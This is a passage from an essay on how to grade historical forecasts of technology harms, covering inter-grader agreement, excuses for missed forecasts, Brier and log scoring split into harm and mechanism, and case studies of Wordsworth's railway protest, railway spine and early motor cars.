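Graders shouldn't know whose forecast they are reading, though a famous author's style may reveal who he is. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, describes how the firm Arb Research graded non-fiction predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Heinlein had written in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years, and the graders marked this wrong because they took him to mean travel for the masses. When a reader objected, one of the people who had collected the data defended the mark and called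 Heinlein "a dishonest bugger in his old age". The mark was probably right, since the passage is about old people retiring to the Moon, but the defense would be easier to trust if it came from someone with no opinion of Heinlein.

Finally, at least two people should grade the same forecasts separately and report how often they agree. The raw figure flatters them, because two people who mark most forecasts as hits will often agree by luck. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

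κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the share of forecasts on which they agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two graders agree on 80% of forecasts and each marks 70% as hits. By chance they would both say "hit" 49% of the time and both say "miss" 9% of the time, so c is 58% and κ is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. They have managed only about half of the agreement that chance left open. When the figure is low, the rule probably needs rewriting, and new graders should then try it. If the first two simply talk until they agree, the result may only show which of them argues better. Karnofsky's account of the Arb project includes no such figure.

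### What to do with ambiguous forecasts

Even a good rule leaves some forecasts undecided. Luu left out the physicist Michio Kaku's statements that something "may" happen, since they are true whether it happens or not. Luu gave one other prediction half a mark, which made Kaku's accuracy 3%, and noted that full credit would have made it 6%, which implies that the half mark was Kaku's entire score. Reporting both figures shows readers how much the result depends on a single judgement. John Naisbitt's book *Megatrends* was too vague to score, so Luu gave only a general impression (better than most) and warned against comparing it with the other futurists' percentages.

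Arb marked predictions correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated their difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). The rating helps readers discount easy successes, though the graders were guessing how obvious a prediction had looked decades earlier. Karnofsky disagreed when they lowered the difficulty rating of Clarke's forecast that satellites would let a person do business from Bali as easily as from London. When an author gave no date, Arb usually filled in the average time span of that author's dated predictions. This keeps undated forecasts in the sample, but leaving the timing entry blank is safer because the filled-in date can create a timing error the author never made.

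Karnofsky reports that about half of Asimov's predictions came true, a similar share of Clarke's, and closer to 35% of Heinlein's. Arb, which scored the predictions, offered to pay for corrections, and readers found some. One concerned Heinlein's prediction that a giant radar network with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb had marked it correct, apparently because autopilots and an airborne command post exist. After a reader objected, Arb changed the mark to ambiguous, but the reader replied that it was "a full miss".

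If a hit rate covers only resolved forecasts, moving a forecast from correct to ambiguous also removes it from the rate. Suppose a writer has 40 correct forecasts, 40 incorrect and 20 ambiguous. Leaving out the ambiguous ones gives a hit rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, so a grader should publish that range.

### Almost right, or only late

Forecasters also grade themselves, and they are good at explaining away their misses. Tetlock's chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* examines how experts reacted when events seemed to confirm or refute their conditional forecasts. In *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, Tetlock (1998) found that experts readily accepted that history had nearly gone another way when this protected a forecast, because they could then say that the predicted event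 had almost happened and they had been almost right. Experts with a strong preference for simple, settled answers were especially likely to reason this way. CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's later book lists two more defences, that the forecast was wrong only about timing and that the forecaster had bad luck.

Peter Diamandis gave the futurist Ray Kurzweil a score of 86% by counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Without those 12, the score is 78%. Luu graded the list that Diamandis had cited and got 7%. The allowance for lateness therefore explains only 8 points of the 79-point gap, and most of the rest presumably comes from a looser reading of the predictions.

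"Only the timing was off" is a fair defence if the event happened later than forecast but before a final date the grader had set. The grader then scores the harm entry as a match and the timing entry as a miss. Until the event happens, the defence isn't fair, because the forecaster could keep postponing the date and never have to admit a mistake. In 2001, Kurzweil expected that within about ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. By 2016 he expected this in 2029, so he had postponed the date by about eighteen years in fifteen.

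A forecaster who claims to have been almost right needs evidence from the time that shows how close the event came. If the survey had found that children lost 40 minutes of sleep, and the rule required 45, the doctor could fairly ask the grader to note beside the miss that it was close. But a grader who does this must also note when a forecast was only narrowly right, which forecasters rarely volunteer.

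A forecaster who gave a probability can reasonably blame a miss on bad luck, because forecasts made at 75% should fail a quarter of the time, but that excuse can only be checked across many forecasts. Someone who gave a warning can also argue that people listened. If parents had followed the doctor's advice and kept wireless sets out of bedrooms, their children would have slept well and the warning would have looked wrong. The doctor would deserve some credit if children lost sleep in homes where parents ignored the advice.

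Redefining the prediction is harder to notice than any of these. In 1997 Peter Leyden and Peter Schwartz forecast in *Wired* magazine 25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment for the whole world. They also listed ten things that could cut the boom short, including an uncontrollable plague and Russia's decline into a kleptocracy. Karpf's *The Curse of the Long Boom* quotes Leyden as later saying that all ten had appeared in some form but "did not stop the overarching story". His evidence was that the internet, China's economy and share prices had all grown, which is true. But the original forecast also promised that everyone would benefit and that a spirit of generosity would return. The ten dangers were the closest it came to describing how it could fail, and once Leyden had decided that they didn't matter, it is hard to see what could have proved him wrong.

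## Calculating separate scores for the harm and the mechanism

Grading a forecast as a match or a miss ignores how confident the forecaster was. The doctor who offered three to one on his warning about wireless sets gets a match for loss of sleep, and so would a colleague who had called it barely possible. To distinguish the two forecasts, a grader needs a scoring rule, which is a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The two best-known are the Brier score and the log score, and the log score divides exactly into one part for the harm and one for the mechanism.

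### The Brier score and the log score

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed adding up the squared gaps between each possible outcome's forecast probability and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if it rains and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if it stays dry. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a certain but wrong one scores 2. Brier's example has ten real forecasts with an average score of 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so an unskilled forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

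The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With base 2 logarithms, the score is in bits, and it falls by one bit each time that probability halves. A forecaster who gave the outcome 50% scores −1, one who gave it 25% scores −2, and one who gave it 100% scores 0.

Both rules reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p but announces q. The Brier score she should expect is

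2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p)

and since lower is better, her best choice is q = p, which makes the first term vanish. If she believes 70%, she expects 0.42 by saying so and 0.60 by claiming to be certain. Her expected log score is

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is highest where p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), and that again means q = p. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if the honest forecast is the only best one. Some natural-looking rules fail the test. If the score were simply the probability given to what happened, our forecaster would expect 0.58 for saying 70% and 0.70 for saying 100%.

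Strict propriety matters to a grader because it keeps authors from earning a better record just by sounding surer than the facts justify. This applies even to a doctor writing in 1925, who wasn't trying to score well and so wasn't influenced by the incentive.

Under the log score, a forecaster who is certain and wrong loses infinitely many points and can never recover. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) gives this as a reason not to use the score unaltered in a training program. The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem on numerical questions by adding a thin uniform layer of probability to every forecast, according to its *Scores FAQ*. A grader of old texts can do something similar by reading "certain" as 99% and "impossible" as 1%.

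### Splitting the log score

The probability of a harm coming about by a particular mechanism is the probability of the harm times the probability of that mechanism given the harm. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

log P(harm and mechanism) = log P(harm) + log P(mechanism given harm)

The first term on the right is the harm score and the second is the mechanism score. Greenberg notes that separate forecasts of two independent events earn the same total as one joint forecast. The equation also holds for a harm and its mechanism, which are not independent, because its last term is a conditional probability.

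Suppose that a school inspector also warned in 1925 that bedroom wireless sets would make city children lose sleep, and gave this a 60% probability. If it happened, he thought it 85% likely that radio waves would be the cause, and he gave 5% each to noise from other people's sets, to children staying up to listen, and to anything else. As before, the children lost sleep because they stayed up to listen.

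The grader also scores a baseline forecast for comparison. For the harm, the baseline uses the base rate for harms of this class among comparable technologies, which is 20% in this example. For the mechanism, it divides its probability evenly among the four candidates.

| | Inspector | Baseline | Inspector's gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.60 | 0.20 | +1.58 |
| Mechanism, given the harm | 0.05 | 0.25 | −2.32 |
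| Harm and mechanism together | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.74 |

Each gain is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the inspector's probability to the baseline's. He gave the harm three times as much probability as the baseline did, so his gain on the harm is log₂ 3, or 1.58. He gave the true mechanism a fifth as much, so his gain on the mechanism is log₂ 0.2, or −2.32. He beats the baseline on the harm but scores below it on the harm and mechanism together, because he gave what happened a probability of 3%, while somebody who knew only the base rate and the list of candidates would have given it 5%. His forecast would have helped parents decide whether to worry, but would have misled them about what to do.

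If the children had slept well, the inspector would have had only a harm score. He had given that outcome a 40% chance, compared with a baseline of 80%, so he would have lost one bit.

The Brier score doesn't divide this way. It also depends on the probabilities an author gave to the wrong mechanisms, so the grader would have to work out how he divided his belief among causes he may never have mentioned. The log score needs only the probability he gave to the true mechanism. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, proves a related result about betting markets that run on scoring rules. A bet that it will rain on Tuesday given that it rains on Monday shouldn't change the market's estimate for Monday, and only the logarithmic rule guarantees this. Similarly, an author's beliefs about the mechanism, given the harm, shouldn't affect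 his harm score.

### What a vague warning earns

Suppose the inspector had instead warned of "a worse childhood". If the baseline for such a broad class is 80% and he says 90%, he gains log₂(0.9/0.8), or 0.17 bits, if he is right and loses 1 bit if he is wrong. Even if he had been completely certain, being right would have gained him only 0.32 bits.

This protection works only if the baseline is for the same broad class as the forecast. If a grader counts any worsening of childhood as a hit but uses the 20% base rate for loss of sleep, the inspector would get 2.17 bits for an almost uninformative forecast.

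### Scoring the whole list

Suppose the inspector's pamphlet named ten harms, each at 60%, and the baseline for each was 20%. He gains 1.58 bits for each harm that occurs and loses one bit for each that doesn't. If two of the ten occur, he gains 3.17 bits and loses 8, which leaves him 4.83 bits behind the baseline. He would need four hits to beat the baseline, and his margin would be only 0.34 bits. If an anthology reprinted only his sentence about sleep, a reader who scored that forecast alone would put him 1.58 bits ahead.

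Adding the scores treats the ten forecasts as separate pieces of evidence. If the pamphlet predicted loss of sleep, yawning in class and children late for school, those three forecasts would probably all be right or all be wrong, so a grader should count them as one or at least calculate the total both ways. Only harms that occurred receive mechanism scores, so it is better to report the average mechanism score for those harms beside the harm total for the whole list.

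A grader can score reassurances the same way. If readers took Robert Hooke's calm about the flying ship to mean a 5% chance of great harm, and the baseline was 20%, he would lose two bits on the harm and have no mechanism score.

Comparing two authors is harder when they wrote about different things. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same situations, because some situations are easier to predict than others. Subtracting a baseline score removes part of this difference in difficulty. Meteorologists often then divide the gain by the largest possible gain, but Gneiting and Raftery point out that such ratios are generally improper, meaning a forecaster can improve her score by misstating her beliefs. The plain difference in bits avoids this problem.

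### Old texts that give no probabilities

These calculations assume that the author gave numerical probabilities, which old texts rarely include. When they are missing, a grader can infer a range of probabilities from the wording, use a simpler scale without probabilities, or decline to score the forecast.

Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) made the most careful attempt to infer probabilities from the wording of forecasts, in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*. They extracted 237 forecasts from 14 documents on political affairs, most of them by the private intelligence company Stratfor. At least three people read each document and wrote down the probability they thought it implied, setting aside their own opinions. Other people judged whether each event had happened, using a list that didn't reveal what the document had predicted.

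The three people who read every document agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70, though one inferred an average probability of 71% and another 62%. Their readings of single sentences could differ much more. One document described Turkey as determined to eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, and the readers inferred probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70% that Turkey would do it. When two judges both gave a verdict on an outcome, they agreed 79% of the time. The inferred probabilities were quite realistic, differing from the actual frequency of events by 11 percentage points on average.

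Readers who know the outcome may read it back into the text. Lehner and colleagues tested for this by having readers assess three of the documents before the predicted events were due, and found no sign that hindsight had made the other eleven look more accurate. This is only mildly reassuring for older forecasts, because the study's readers might well have forgotten, or never known, how a minor dispute in Sudan ended. Everyone who reads a warning about motor cars knows that cars went on to kill people.

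Lehner and colleagues also found that the documents mostly contained forecasts that were hard to make and that the analysts thought likely. They calculated that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who published only forecasts near 75% would look inaccurate, with an average error of at least 37 percentage points. Books of warnings probably have the same bias. Comparing the author with a baseline on the same harms reduces the problem, because both are scored on the same hard cases.

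For common words, a grader can start from experiments on how people understand them. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools several of these. For "likely", one found an average of 72%, and another, by Beyth-Marom, found that the middle half of answers ran from 55% to 85%. Lehner and colleagues, also citing Beyth-Marom, give a spread of 30% to 80%. The two accounts don't fit together well, but either is a good reason to use a range rather than a single number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people understand five expressions, from "very unlikely" through "possible" to "very likely", consistently enough for doctors and intelligence agencies to build standard scales on them. A grader can sort an author's phrases into those five classes, but an old text probably doesn't support more precision than that.

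According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people read a word like "likely" as a higher probability when the event is common. Among equally common events, they read it as higher when the consequences are severe. Readers may therefore assign a higher probability to "likely to kill thousands" than to "likely to annoy thousands", even if both authors were equally sure. To test for this effect, a grader can replace the harm with the word "this" and see whether readers assign a different probability.

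A language model shouldn't do the whole job. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* also reports that a model's interpretation of words like "likely" shifts with its prior estimate of whether the statement is true, and by much more than a person's does. A model trained on data about how many people cars have killed is therefore poorly suited to judging what a writer in 1900 meant by "likely".

The simpler scale avoids inventing numbers. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* gives the points that Arb Research assigned: 2 for correct, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 for incorrect. Spicer considers the Brier score inappropriate for such texts, which is fair when the grader would mostly be guessing the author's confidence. Points are also easier to explain and check. A grader can score the harm and the mechanism separately, which would give the inspector 2 for the harm and 0 for the mechanism.

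However, points have two serious weaknesses. An author who wrote "perhaps" gets the same 2 as one who wrote "without doubt". Obvious predictions also get full marks, so an author can raise the average by padding a book with safe ones. Adding the two columns doesn't help either, because there is no particular reason for a point on the mechanism to count the same as a point on the harm.

Declining to score is best when the text gives no sign of how sure its author was. But a grader who declined every text without a number would lose nearly all the historical record, including Lana. A grader can combine the three approaches, using ranges where the wording expresses confidence, points where it shows only what the author expected, and no score for the rest. The grader should sort the forecasts before looking at outcomes and publish how many fell into each group.

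### Checking whether a verdict survives

When a score depends on ranges, the grader has to recalculate it at both ends of each range. This would be necessary if the inspector had written "likely" instead of 60%, and the grader was also unsure about the baselines and about how much probability to give a mechanism the inspector had hardly considered.

| Assumption changed | Harm | Mechanism | Total |
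|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.58 | −2.32 | −0.74 |
| "Likely" means 50% | +1.32 | −2.32 | −1.00 |
| "Likely" means 85% | +2.09 | −2.32 | −0.23 |
| Base rate of the harm is 10% | +2.58 | −2.32 | +0.26 |
| Baseline gives the true mechanism 10% | +1.58 | −1.00 | +0.58 |
| Inspector gave the true mechanism 1% | +1.58 | −4.64 | −3.06 |

In every row, the inspector beats the baseline on the harm and loses to it on the mechanism, but the total changes sign twice. The total is positive when the product of the two baseline probabilities is less than 0.03, the probability he gave to the harm and the true mechanism together. A grader could produce the fifth row just by listing ten possible mechanisms instead of four and giving them equal probability, so the list, like everything else, needs to be fixed in advance.

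The choice of scoring rule can also decide which forecast has the better total. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) shows that adding proper scores for separate parts of a forecast gives another proper score, so a grader may add a Brier score for the harm to one for the mechanism. On the original numbers, the inspector gets 0.32 + 1.63 = 1.95 and the baseline gets 1.28 + 0.75 = 2.03. Lower is better, so the inspector now wins narrowly. Under both rules, he does better than the baseline on the harm and worse on the mechanism, but the winner on the total changes because the Brier score limits the penalty for one bad miss. It is therefore fair to call the overall result too close to decide.

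Even when an author states odds, the total score may be uncertain. The doctor gave odds of three to one that radio waves would cause loss of sleep, so his probability for loss of sleep from any cause was between 75% and the cap of 99%. Against the same baseline, his harm score is a gain of 1.91 to 2.31 bits. But he had at most 24 percentage points left for loss of sleep through late listening, and may have given it as little as one. His total could be anywhere from −2.32 to +2.26 bits.

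The verdict on Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's list of 100 innovations holds up better, although the list concerns technologies, not harms. Albright's panel accepted about 45 of the forecasts. The milder reading of Kahn and Wiener's confidence that Muehlhauser considers would give each forecast a probability of roughly 65% to 90%. Their average log score would be −1.90 bits at 90% and −1.11 at 65%. Assigning 50% to every forecast would have scored −1. That is a crude baseline, but Kahn and Wiener score below it on any reading above 50%, so the dispute over their wording doesn't matter much here. The panel's judgments matter more. At 65% each, Kahn and Wiener would have matched the baseline if the panel had accepted 58 forecasts instead of 45.

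### Partial credit for a mechanism that was nearly right

Noise from other people's sets is closer to the truth about the children's sleep than radio waves are, because it involves sound. The log score doesn't reflect this, so a forecaster who gave late listening 5% gets the same mechanism score whether the other 95% went to noise or to radio waves. Gneiting and Raftery report that atmospheric scientists have objected to this and prefer rules sensitive to distance, under which a forecast of 20 degrees beats one of 5 when the temperature turns out to be 21.

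Mechanisms have no standard unit of measurement, so the grader has to make a scale. One way is to write each mechanism as a chain of links and use the fraction of links on which two chains differ as the distance between them. Suppose the grader uses two links, what the radio gives off (waves or sound) and whether the child wants to stay awake (no or yes). Late listening is then sound and yes. Noise is sound and no, so it differs from late listening on one link of two, a distance of 0.5. Radio waves are waves and no, so they differ on both links, a distance of 1.

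Gneiting and Raftery prove that a score of the following form is proper, provided that the distances meet a mathematical condition, which counts of differing links always do:

score = ½ E d(X, X′) − E d(X, x)

Here x is the true mechanism, X and X′ are two mechanisms drawn at random from the forecaster's own probabilities, d is the distance between mechanisms, and E means the average. The second term is the forecaster's average distance from the truth. The first offsets the penalty for honestly spreading her probability across several mechanisms. Without it, she would expect to score best by putting all her probability on the mechanism she thought would be closest to the truth on average, even if she believed in several.

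A perfect forecast scores 0. The forecaster who favoured noise scores about −0.45 (0.024 − 0.475), and the one who favoured radio waves scores about −0.90 (0.048 − 0.95). The penalty for noise, the near miss, is therefore half the penalty for radio waves, the complete miss. These scores are not in bits, so adding them to a harm score would require choosing a conversion rate. Reporting them beside the log scores is simpler.

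The grader has to define the links and set the distances before looking at the outcome, because someone who already knows the outcome could justify almost any score. If Lana's chain is divided into four links, two are wrong (the spheres can't lift the ship, and people on the ground can shoot back), so his distance is 0.5. An admirer could divide the parts he got right into eight small steps and bring the distance down to 0.2. A critic could say that only the two faulty links were ever in doubt and put it at 1. The proof also assumes that the distances are the same whichever mechanism turns out to be true, so if somebody adjusts the scale after the event, honest forecasts are no longer guaranteed the best expected score.

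A grader who doesn't want to set distances can divide the log score further by scoring each link, given the ones before it. Both forecasters still lose 4.32 bits in total. The one who expected radio waves loses them all on the first link, because she gave sound only 5%. The one who expected noise loses them all on the second, because she was nearly sure that the children would want to sleep.

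## Scoring warnings about railways and cars

The wireless doctor and the school inspector are invented characters, which is why their forecasts fitted the scorecard neatly. Real warnings, such as William Wordsworth's protest against a railway to Windermere, are more difficult to score. He feared that trains would bring crowds to the Lake District. Early traffic figures suggest that he was right about the trains, although his warning can look like the right harm with the wrong mechanism because most of the crowds eventually came by car. It is harder to say whether the crowds were a harm.

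### Wordsworth's railway

In 1844 a local paper manufacturer, Cornelius Nicholson, proposed a railway from Kendal to Ambleside, near the head of Windermere. Wordsworth, then 74 and Poet Laureate, lived just beyond Ambleside. According to an Open University record of Elizabeth Barrett's reading, the *Morning Post* printed his sonnet against the railway on 16 October. A grader can score very little of it. In the lines quoted in Interesting Literature's *A Short Analysis of William Wordsworth’s ‘On the Projected Kendal and Windermere Railway’* (2019), Wordsworth says that long-cherished plans for retirement "must perish", and then calls on the winds and torrents to protest.

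The two letters Wordsworth sent to the same newspaper in December are more definite. The Spectator printed long extracts from the first on 14 December to mock it. Wordsworth argued that the district had few goods to send or receive, and that its staple was "its beauty and its character of seclusion and retirement". He expected wrestling matches, boat races, "pot-houses and beer-shops". In a passage quoted on the website johndobson.info, he asked for protection from cheap trains "pouring out their hundreds at a time along the margin of Windermere".

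| Entry | What Wordsworth forecast | Rule for a match | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | A railway to Windermere | Passenger trains to within two miles of the lake | Line opened in April 1847 | Match |
| Harm class | Loss of seclusion | Visitors to the lake at least triple | About ten times the earlier road traffic | Match |
| Victims | Residents, and visitors who want quiet | People living or staying near the lake | The same people | Match |
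| Scale | Hundreds at a time | Trainloads of day trippers | Day trips from Manchester and other cities | Probable match |
| Timing | No date | | Within a year of opening | No mark |
| Mechanism | Cheap trains bring town workers | Most of the extra visitors come by rail | By rail at first, later by road | Match for the first crowds |
| Stated confidence | No odds | | | No mark |

The traffic figure comes from *Railways and the Lake District 1840–1880*, which compares the number of passengers in the line's first year with the number of people who had paid tolls on the Kendal–Windermere road a few years earlier. This comparison probably exaggerates the increase, since people on foot may not have paid tolls and some of the passengers were locals. An increase half as large would still satisfy the rule.

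A grader should take the threshold for crowd size from the forecast. Wordsworth wrote about hundreds, and by that threshold he was right about both the harm and the mechanism. The case for a wrong mechanism rests on Lake District National Park's *Geography Resources*, in which the park authority writes that the railway improved access but that the motor car "brought the high visitor numbers", first in charabancs (early motor coaches) and later in private cars. In 2024 the district had 17.73 million tourists, who spent 26.85 million days there, or about 74,000 people on an average day. The railway would fail as a mechanism if the card required crowds of that size.

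Cars then brought the same harm on a larger scale, by a different mechanism. Wordsworth's reasoning covers them fairly well, because it depends on cheap transport bringing so many people to a quiet place that it is no longer quiet. By 1939 a London newspaper was blaming cars and defending trains, which it called one of "the last strongholds of romance" in a landscape befouled by petrol pumps and exhaust fumes. The New Zealand Railways Magazine, which had an interest in promoting rail travel, reprinted the remark in *Strongholds of Romance* (1939).

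Wordsworth's greater fear was that the line would continue through Grasmere to Keswick, but this part of his warning was never tested. In 1845 he told a nephew that surveyors had planned a route immediately behind his house. The company stopped at the hamlet of Birthwaite, later renamed Windermere, about a mile from Bowness. *Railways and the Lake District* attributes this mainly to cost, while johndobson.info's *The 1844 Railway Issue (contra)* credits Wordsworth's fame and powerful friends. When rumours of an extension returned in 1875, a shoe manufacturer named Robert Somervell collected three to four thousand signatures against it and recruited the critic John Ruskin. Nobody brought a Bill to Parliament. If the protests helped stop the line, Wordsworth's warning partly prevented what it foretold, and a grader should leave this part blank instead of marking it as a miss.

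### Was crowding the harm he meant?

Wordsworth cared about seclusion, but nobody measured quiet in 1847, so visitor numbers serve as a rough estimate of how much was lost. They work reasonably well for the shore of Windermere but less well for the district as a whole. According to the Lake District National Park, most visitors now come for the scenery, walking, and peace and quiet, and presumably many of them still find quiet there.

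The park authority also lists harms from tourism that Wordsworth did not forecast in these extracts, including eroded footpaths, overloaded sewers and holiday homes that raise house prices for local people. Scoring him on "damage to the Lake District" would credit him with all of these, but that class is so broad that almost any change would fit it. He did name beer shops, but as a moral danger, so a grader who only counts pubs would miss what worried him.

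*Wordsworth*, F. W. H. Myers's 1881 biography, goes further and says that the danger to the local peasantry had "assumed grave proportions". Its main support is an 1876 passage by Ruskin, who praises his neighbours' honesty and then asks what an influx from the manufacturing towns will do to them. That passage is itself a forecast, so it can't count as evidence that Wordsworth's had come true. Myers also shared Wordsworth's opinion of the railways.

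### Was it a harm at all?

The *Preston Guardian* forecast nearly the same event as Wordsworth but welcomed it. On 30 November 1844, as quoted in johndobson.info's *The 1844 Railway issue (pro)*, it said that "all that would be changed, would be the solitude of the region". It expected happy faces and voices to give the mountains "added cheerfulness". A grader who looks only at visitor numbers has to give both forecasts the same mark.

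Wordsworth called the change a harm partly out of class prejudice. He objected to "transferring at once uneducated persons in large bodies" to scenery they had not learned to enjoy, and suggested they take Sunday walks in nearby fields instead. He cited as evidence a Manchester tradesman who had looked at a fine rock below Wordsworth's house and wished "that ugly lump" out of the way.

The Spectator answered that Wordsworth seemed to want preserves for poets, like those for partridges. It also noticed a weakness in his claim that the rich are no happier than the poor. If exclusive pleasures matter so little, it asked, why does nobody at Windermere long for the smoky districts around Manchester? Richard Monckton Milnes replied in verse that Wordsworth's own poems had drawn people to the Lakes. The writer Harriet Martineau thought the residents might benefit. She described local families living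 "in stench, huddled together in cabins", and hoped the railway would bring strangers with better ideas about sanitation.

These replies are easy to double-count. One of the websites attributes a sentence about the Cockney's delight in nature to the *Carlisle Journal*, but the same sentence appears in *The Spectator*'s article. Both may have published it, since Victorian newspapers often reprinted each other, but it still counts as one reply.

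Some later scholars defend Wordsworth. Wingfield (2021), in *Romanticism on "The Line?"*, argues that he wanted to protect poor workers from commercial schemes and that his critics were unjust. The second sonnet gives this some support, since in it Wordsworth blames "the Thirst of Gold" and not the passengers (quoted in Songs from the Age of Steam). *Wordsworth and Railways* finds his views more complex than either snobbery or early environmentalism, and sometimes contradictory. He had earlier praised steam power so warmly that railway promoters borrowed his words.

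It helps to score Wordsworth's two claims separately. He said that people who valued the seclusion would lose it, and around Windermere they did. He also said that working people would gain little from the trip, which was probably wrong, since factory workers from the surrounding counties chose to come on their days off. The loss of seclusion harmed some people even if every tripper was delighted. To call the railway harmful overall, a grader would have to weigh that loss against the trippers' pleasure, which Wordsworth gave almost no weight. So the scorecard should record "loss of seclusion for those who had it", and shouldn't be read as a verdict on the railway.

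### Railway spine

By 1864 British railways were causing 36 deaths and 700 injuries a year, according to Grant's *The rise and fall of railway spine*. Some passengers walked away from collisions apparently unhurt, but days or weeks later developed tremors, paralysis, memory loss or nightmares about collisions, which puzzled Victorian doctors. Charles Dickens, who survived a derailment at Staplehurst in 1865, remained afraid of trains.

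These passengers sued, and the courts asked surgeons whether their injuries were real. One surgeon, Frederic Skey, had already said in 1857 that some claimants were frauds. One man he described claimed concussion of the brain and spine after a baggage cart hit him, then went snipe shooting and rowed in rough seas, but still won £2,000.

John Eric Erichsen, a surgeon at University College Hospital in London, offered a physical explanation for the sufferers' symptoms in *On railway and other injuries of the nervous system* (1866). He believed that a jolt could shake the spinal cord without damaging the bones around it. He compared this to dropping a watch, which usually keeps working if the glass breaks but tends to stop if the glass stays whole. He thought the concussion of the cord then led to progressive inflammation. Doctors could not inspect a living patient's cord, so for years nobody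 could refute him.

Herbert Page, a surgeon at St Mary's Hospital, argued that fright alone could produce the symptoms. Davidson, in *Herbert William Page and the railway spine controversy*, dates the first edition of Page's book to 1883 and traces it to a prize essay of 1881. Grant dates the argument to 1885, when the second edition appeared. Page's best example was a railwayman who collapsed because he thought a train had run over his foot, when the wheel had only taken the heel off his boot.

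Page also worked for two railway companies and testified for them, which is a good reason to check his theory carefully. But the companies would have gained more from Skey's theory that the patients were faking. The evidence mostly supported Page. In 1895 the American neurologist Francis Dercum reported autopsies of two patients who had had symptoms for years, and microscopic examination of the brain and spinal cord "gave no decided result". Two autopsies are not many, and a microscope of the 1890s could have missed subtle damage, but Erichsen himself eventually accepted that psychological causes played a part.

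Erichsen's book was mainly a diagnosis of people who were already ill, so it is not a forecast of harm in the way that Wordsworth's letters are. The harm was also not second-order, because a collision is a failure of the railway. Most of the scorecard, including the harm score, therefore stays blank. But Erichsen's theory implied that an examination of the spinal cord would show inflammation. That prediction about the mechanism gets a miss on the evidence so far, while Page's account gets at least a partial match.

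The illness was real even though Erichsen was wrong about its mechanism. A judge who rejected every claim once the spinal theory failed would have agreed with Skey for the wrong reason and denied compensation to people who were suffering. The same dispute returned in the First World War, when doctors first blamed shell shock on tiny brain injuries from explosions. Psychological explanations gained ground when soldiers who had never been near an explosion developed the same symptoms.

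Page saw that terror can cause lasting illness, but he worked without the modern diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and a grader shouldn't credit him with discovering it. Davidson thinks that Page's description resembles the current definition, and the sleeplessness, easy startling and avoidance of noise do resemble it. But Page also listed diarrhoea and heavy menstrual bleeding, which aren't in that definition. Grant quotes a *Lancet* article of 2001, which says only that historians "like to see" railway spine as part of a line running through shell shock to PTSD.

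### Railway madness

Some Victorians also believed that a train journey could drive a healthy person mad even without an accident. Harrington writes in *The Neuroses of the Railway* that arguments against railways often drew on a feeling that they were unnatural and at odds with the human mind and body. In the 1860s and 1870s British newspapers printed alarming stories about passengers who suddenly began raving in a closed compartment, and some writers blamed the noise and vibration.

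These fears are better documented than the Bavarian medical report that nobody can find. *The Lancet* published the findings of a commission on railway travel and public health in 1862. Davidson presents the commission as a response to anxiety that Erichsen had helped create. But Erichsen's book came out in 1866, so at least some of the anxiety must be older.

A reasonable matching rule would require more insanity among people who travelled a great deal, such as railway guards and daily commuters, than among similar people who did not. A few frightening incidents are not enough, because with hundreds of millions of journeys a year, some passengers were bound to have a breakdown on a train, just as others had one at home. Nobody seems to have shown that frequent travellers had higher rates of insanity, even though trains later became much faster and people used them far more. Railway madness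 was therefore probably a false alarm, but the verdict can't be much firmer because nobody in the 1860s made the comparison properly.

Railway spine doesn't vindicate the forecast, even though both involve trains and disturbed minds, because the forecast was about sitting in a moving carriage and railway spine was about surviving a crash.

### Rich motorists and socialist farmers

The first cars drew complaints very like the ones about trains. *The Arrival of Motorcars* describes how Henry Sturmey drove a car over Kirkstone Pass in the Lake District in 1897. Within a decade motorists had reached every part of the district, and residents were complaining about dust, noise, fumes and speed. When someone proposed a road over the remote Styhead Pass, opponents brought up Wordsworth again.

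Only rich people could afford a car in those years, so complaints about danger were often complaints about class. In the House of Commons in 1903, the MP Cathcart Wason accused the rich of claiming a right to drive everyone else off the roads. Like most such complaints, his was about the present, but a grader could treat it as a forecast by reading it as "reckless rich drivers will kill many more people unless somebody stops them". That reading seems fair because Parliament was debating what cars should be allowed to do in future.

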